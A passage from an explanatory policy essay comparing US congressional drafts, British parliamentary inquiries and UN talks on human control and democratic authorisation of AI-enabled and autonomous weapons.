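Trump's memorandum replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Congress did not vote on either the rule or its withdrawal.

Less formal documents bind officials even more loosely. The Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring, come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's October audit, described the memo as "not a department instruction", KJZZ reports. Six of the ten officials her team surveyed had identified risks in using their systems in the field.

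### The Senate committee's clauses

The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual law on defence policy, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on 10 June. The Republican majority accepted rules on autonomous weapons that largely follow a bill two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

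The committee would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It took this standard from the directive, which requires designs that *allow* people to exercise judgment, but the Senate text requires people to exercise it. A commander who unthinkingly let a well-designed system run would therefore breach the Senate's rule more clearly than the directive. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

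The Senate text is more specific than the directive about interrupting a weapon. It requires that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its attack, and return it to manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The directive requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, but it does not mention manual control. Read strictly, the Senate's clause would rule out weapons that leave humans out of the loop. Operators cannot return a munition to manual control if its radio link has failed, and the danger of jamming is a major reason to make weapons autonomous. Unless a timed self-destruct is enough to satisfy the clause, the munition in the radar example might violate it even if the officer had good reason to launch it.

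Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. An auditor could then find out what the software had relied on, but not how carefully the officer had checked its choice. The reason a munition matched a radar signal to its library is easy to record. With a large AI model, the recorded "logic" may be an explanation the model produced afterwards, which might not be the real reason for its choice.

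A new repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth recording because people outside the armed forces are unlikely to hear of them. When an officer rejects a bad target in time, journalists have no civilian deaths to investigate. But the repository's value depends on what the Pentagon counts as a failure. If Maven recommended the Minab school because a database was out of date, the software may have worked as intended, and officials could argue that the strike did not belong there.

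The text would make the directive's review process law and require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that systems work against enemies who adapt. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The decline of the civilian-harm programme suggests that a legal duty can go unfulfilled when the staff responsible for it leave.

The committee's categorical prohibition would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which members of both parties had sought in 2023. A statute would restore some of the protection that disappeared with Biden's guidance, and a later president could not remove it alone. But the ban would allow AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a person can keep the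 final decision and still depend heavily on what a machine recommends.

The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. A legislature can want both more autonomous weapons and firmer control over each of them without contradiction, but in practice the two aims compete for testers, trained operators and time, and the budget request favours production. "Maximize uses" is also weak consent to a class of weapon, because it encourages autonomy in general without deciding whether a machine may, for example, select human targets in a city.

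In these clauses a legislature uses its authority to require human control, so each standard strengthens the other. A new defence secretary cannot withdraw the requirement, and Congress can use it to judge what the armed forces do. The main weakness is the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text does not directly address it, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still exempt a weapon from review. They suggest that Congress require an update whenever a waiver lasts longer than the Pentagon first predicted. They would also consider letting detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that legislators have to reconsider them.

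### The House bills and the unfinished act

The House Armed Services Committee would leave more of the drafting to the Pentagon. A section of its *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a version printed in May, gives the department a year to update its policies. It lists subjects the policies must cover, such as override mechanisms, but does not specify the rules. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a later version adds procedures to identify the human commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

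The House text is stronger on decision-support systems than the directive is. It covers software that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software that develops targets. That would bring Maven under the same policy review as an autonomous drone. CSIS similarly proposes treating the AI-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's text | House committee's text |
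|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Designs must allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Personnel must exercise that judgment and be able to stop the system | The Pentagon must write rules on intervention and override |
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons and military AI | The same weapons as the directive, plus software that influences the use of force |
| Records | Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology | Records of target data and logic, and an incident repository | Rules on auditing and tracing, and an incident-reporting programme |
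| Exceptions | The deputy secretary may waive the senior review | Does not directly address the waiver | Safeguards and notifications for systems in temporary or conditional use |

The House would also require reports to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. The existing report is annual. But another section of the bill aims to make new AI models available on the Pentagon's main platforms within 30 days of their public release. If the department met both targets, it could adopt several generations of models before finishing the policy on how to use them.

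A separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would put a firmer rule into the statute itself. For five years, it would require a source other than AI to confirm a target, except in missile defence. Even under this rule, officials might have accepted the outdated database entry on the Minab school as confirmation, because the database is not an AI system. The time limit fits the legal argument for human control, which may weaken as machines improve, but it fits poorly with the dignity argument, because a person's right to have someone consider their life would not expire after five years.

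None of these provisions was law by early December. Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*, notes that Congress was still negotiating the final defence act on 28 November. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes negotiators merging the House and Senate versions. The negotiators could keep the Senate's requirements, adopt the House's instruction to the Pentagon, combine the two or drop both.

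The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The president can create such a command under existing law and need only notify Congress within 60 days, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Congress has some leverage, because the Senate must confirm the commander and the budget powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would permit a similar command, but support for it in the final act looks doubtful, according to the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

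Congress has more direct power over the money. The administration wanted to fund much of the expansion through reconciliation, a fast-track procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. That request included $53.6 billion for drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators instead proposed an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group through the annual budget. The choice of procedure affects consent because a single large payment lets the Pentagon buy weapons for years after one vote, while annual funding gives legislators regular chances to attach conditions or stop funding.

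### A British inquiry and a resolution by parliaments

In Britain, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems called for both standards in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. It wanted human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, and argued that the government needed public confidence and democratic endorsement to develop and use such weapons. Parliament would therefore need enough time and information to examine policy in advance, and ministers should not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The unelected Lords could not provide democratic endorsement themselves, but the committee could give the public and the elected Commons evidence to help them decide.

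The government replied in February 2024 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. But it rejected the committee's recommendation to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. Without one, Parliament would find it hard to tell whether a new drone broke the promise.

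Later policy developed human control mainly as an internal procedure. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued a rulebook on dependable AI, which makes named senior officers responsible for using AI ethically. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made greater use of autonomy and AI an immediate priority, and the government announced a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027.

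None of these documents gave Parliament a vote on particular weapons. British law does not require a vote on war either, because ministers can send forces into combat under the royal prerogative, the powers they exercise in the monarch's name. Governments have often sought the Commons' approval since the Iraq vote of 2003, but Theresa May's government joined air strikes on Syria in April 2018 without seeking it first.

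The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of about 180 national parliaments, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in March 2024. It urged parliaments to address the issue, support international rules and help keep humans in control of force. A parliament that followed this advice would bring the two standards together much as the Senate committee did. But the resolution is not binding, and the US Congress is not a member of the union. China's National People's Congress is a member, although it does not reject its leaders' proposals. Members can endorse a role for parliaments without agreeing that a parliament should be able to defeat the government.

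### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The UN talks in Geneva concern only the use of weapons. None of the five measures in the experts' December 2025 draft would require legislative approval, and neither does the requirement of "control and human judgment" in the report they adopted in September 2026.

On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to prepare a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

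The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it supported further talks on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A majority could begin treaty negotiations outside the Geneva process, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did, but the states most likely to use autonomous weapons might not join.

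The United States and China, the two leading military AI powers, have also discussed human control. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

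Voice of America (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. Bessent's word, "involved", is also weaker than China's "control". An officer who approves a list of targets in 20 seconds is involved in each decision, and an officer who launches a munition and has no further contact with it may be too.

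### Why rivals can agree on human control

Governments as different as the American and the Chinese can discuss human control because it does not affect who governs. A general in a dictatorship can approve targets as carefully as a general in a democracy. Like other rules of the law of war, a rule about approving targets can bind both sides of a conflict equally, even if each considers the other's government illegitimate. Autocrats also have a selfish reason to want human control, since a ruler whose power rests on command of the armed forces has little use for weapons that act without orders.

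A treaty mandating democratic authorisation would require an autocracy to change its form of government, or at least appear to. China could technically comply by having its legislature approve every weapon the leadership proposed. To prevent this, the treaty would have to define free elections and an independent parliament, and someone would have to judge whether each country had them.

Democracies would also resist, because their constitutions divide power over war in different ways and few would let foreign governments decide whether the division was adequate. Treaty negotiators also work for the executive, which has the most to lose from stronger oversight. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, although many of the countries that negotiated it are democracies.

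Governments have nevertheless made such a promise before. In 1994 the members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, including Russia and Belarus, adopted a code of conduct on security. They undertook to keep their armed forces under authorities with democratic legitimacy and to have legislatures approve defence spending. The code shows that autocracies and democracies can sign the same text on democratic control, at least at a hopeful moment. But it is only politically binding, and it did not stop Russia or Belarus from becoming more autocratic.

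### What the agreement is worth

Governments agree more easily when each can interpret the terms for itself. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that combine several features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Under that description, a weapon with a working off switch could escape a ban. The American directive allows a commander to launch a weapon that chooses its own targets. Both governments could therefore promise human control and still build most of the weapons they plan to.

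A vague promise can still be useful if it leads to precise rules. The Geneva experts now have a definition of autonomous weapons and two years to write rules, which is more than diplomats had in 2014. Limits on area, duration and types of target are easier to negotiate than the meaning of "control" because officials can write them into orders and investigators can later check whether they were followed.

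Checking compliance would be harder than with many earlier weapons. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. The best evidence would be the records of each attack, which armed forces keep secret. Even Congress has to ask whether a human verified a target in Iran, and a foreign inspector is unlikely to learn more. Governments could preserve tamper-proof records and release them after suspected violations, but no army will readily show an enemy how its software recognises targets.

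Some parts of democratic authorisation are much easier to verify than human control of targeting. Without access to any classified system, anyone can look up whether a legislature voted for a war, how each member voted and what the resolution allowed. The Senate's votes on Iran are public, but only a few people know how the officers who approved the strikes spent their time. It is harder to verify whether representatives consented to a secret cyber weapon or understood a line in the budget.

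The two standards have nearly opposite strengths as policy instruments. Rival states can agree to require human control of targeting, but it will be hard to verify that anyone complies. A country's voters and courts can partly enforce democratic oversight, but its government cannot realistically demand it from an enemy. It therefore makes sense for a democracy to seek international agreements on human control and legislate for both standards at home, without waiting for other states to accept democratic oversight.

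The Geneva rules will also leave open who may start a war. The treaties on mines and chemical weapons have the same gap, and the UN Charter already forbids aggression. The danger is that a government will present human approval of its strikes as evidence that its war is legitimate.

In the United States, the two standards are also being pursued through separate bills. The Senate committee's clauses on autonomous weapons would apply whether or not Congress had authorised the war. The Democrats are trying to restrict offensive operations against Iran through the next government funding law, which would still allow self-defence, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Either measure could pass without the other, so Congress could limit the war without changing how the Pentagon uses AI to fight it, or give officers clearer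 duties when they use autonomous weapons in a war it never approved.
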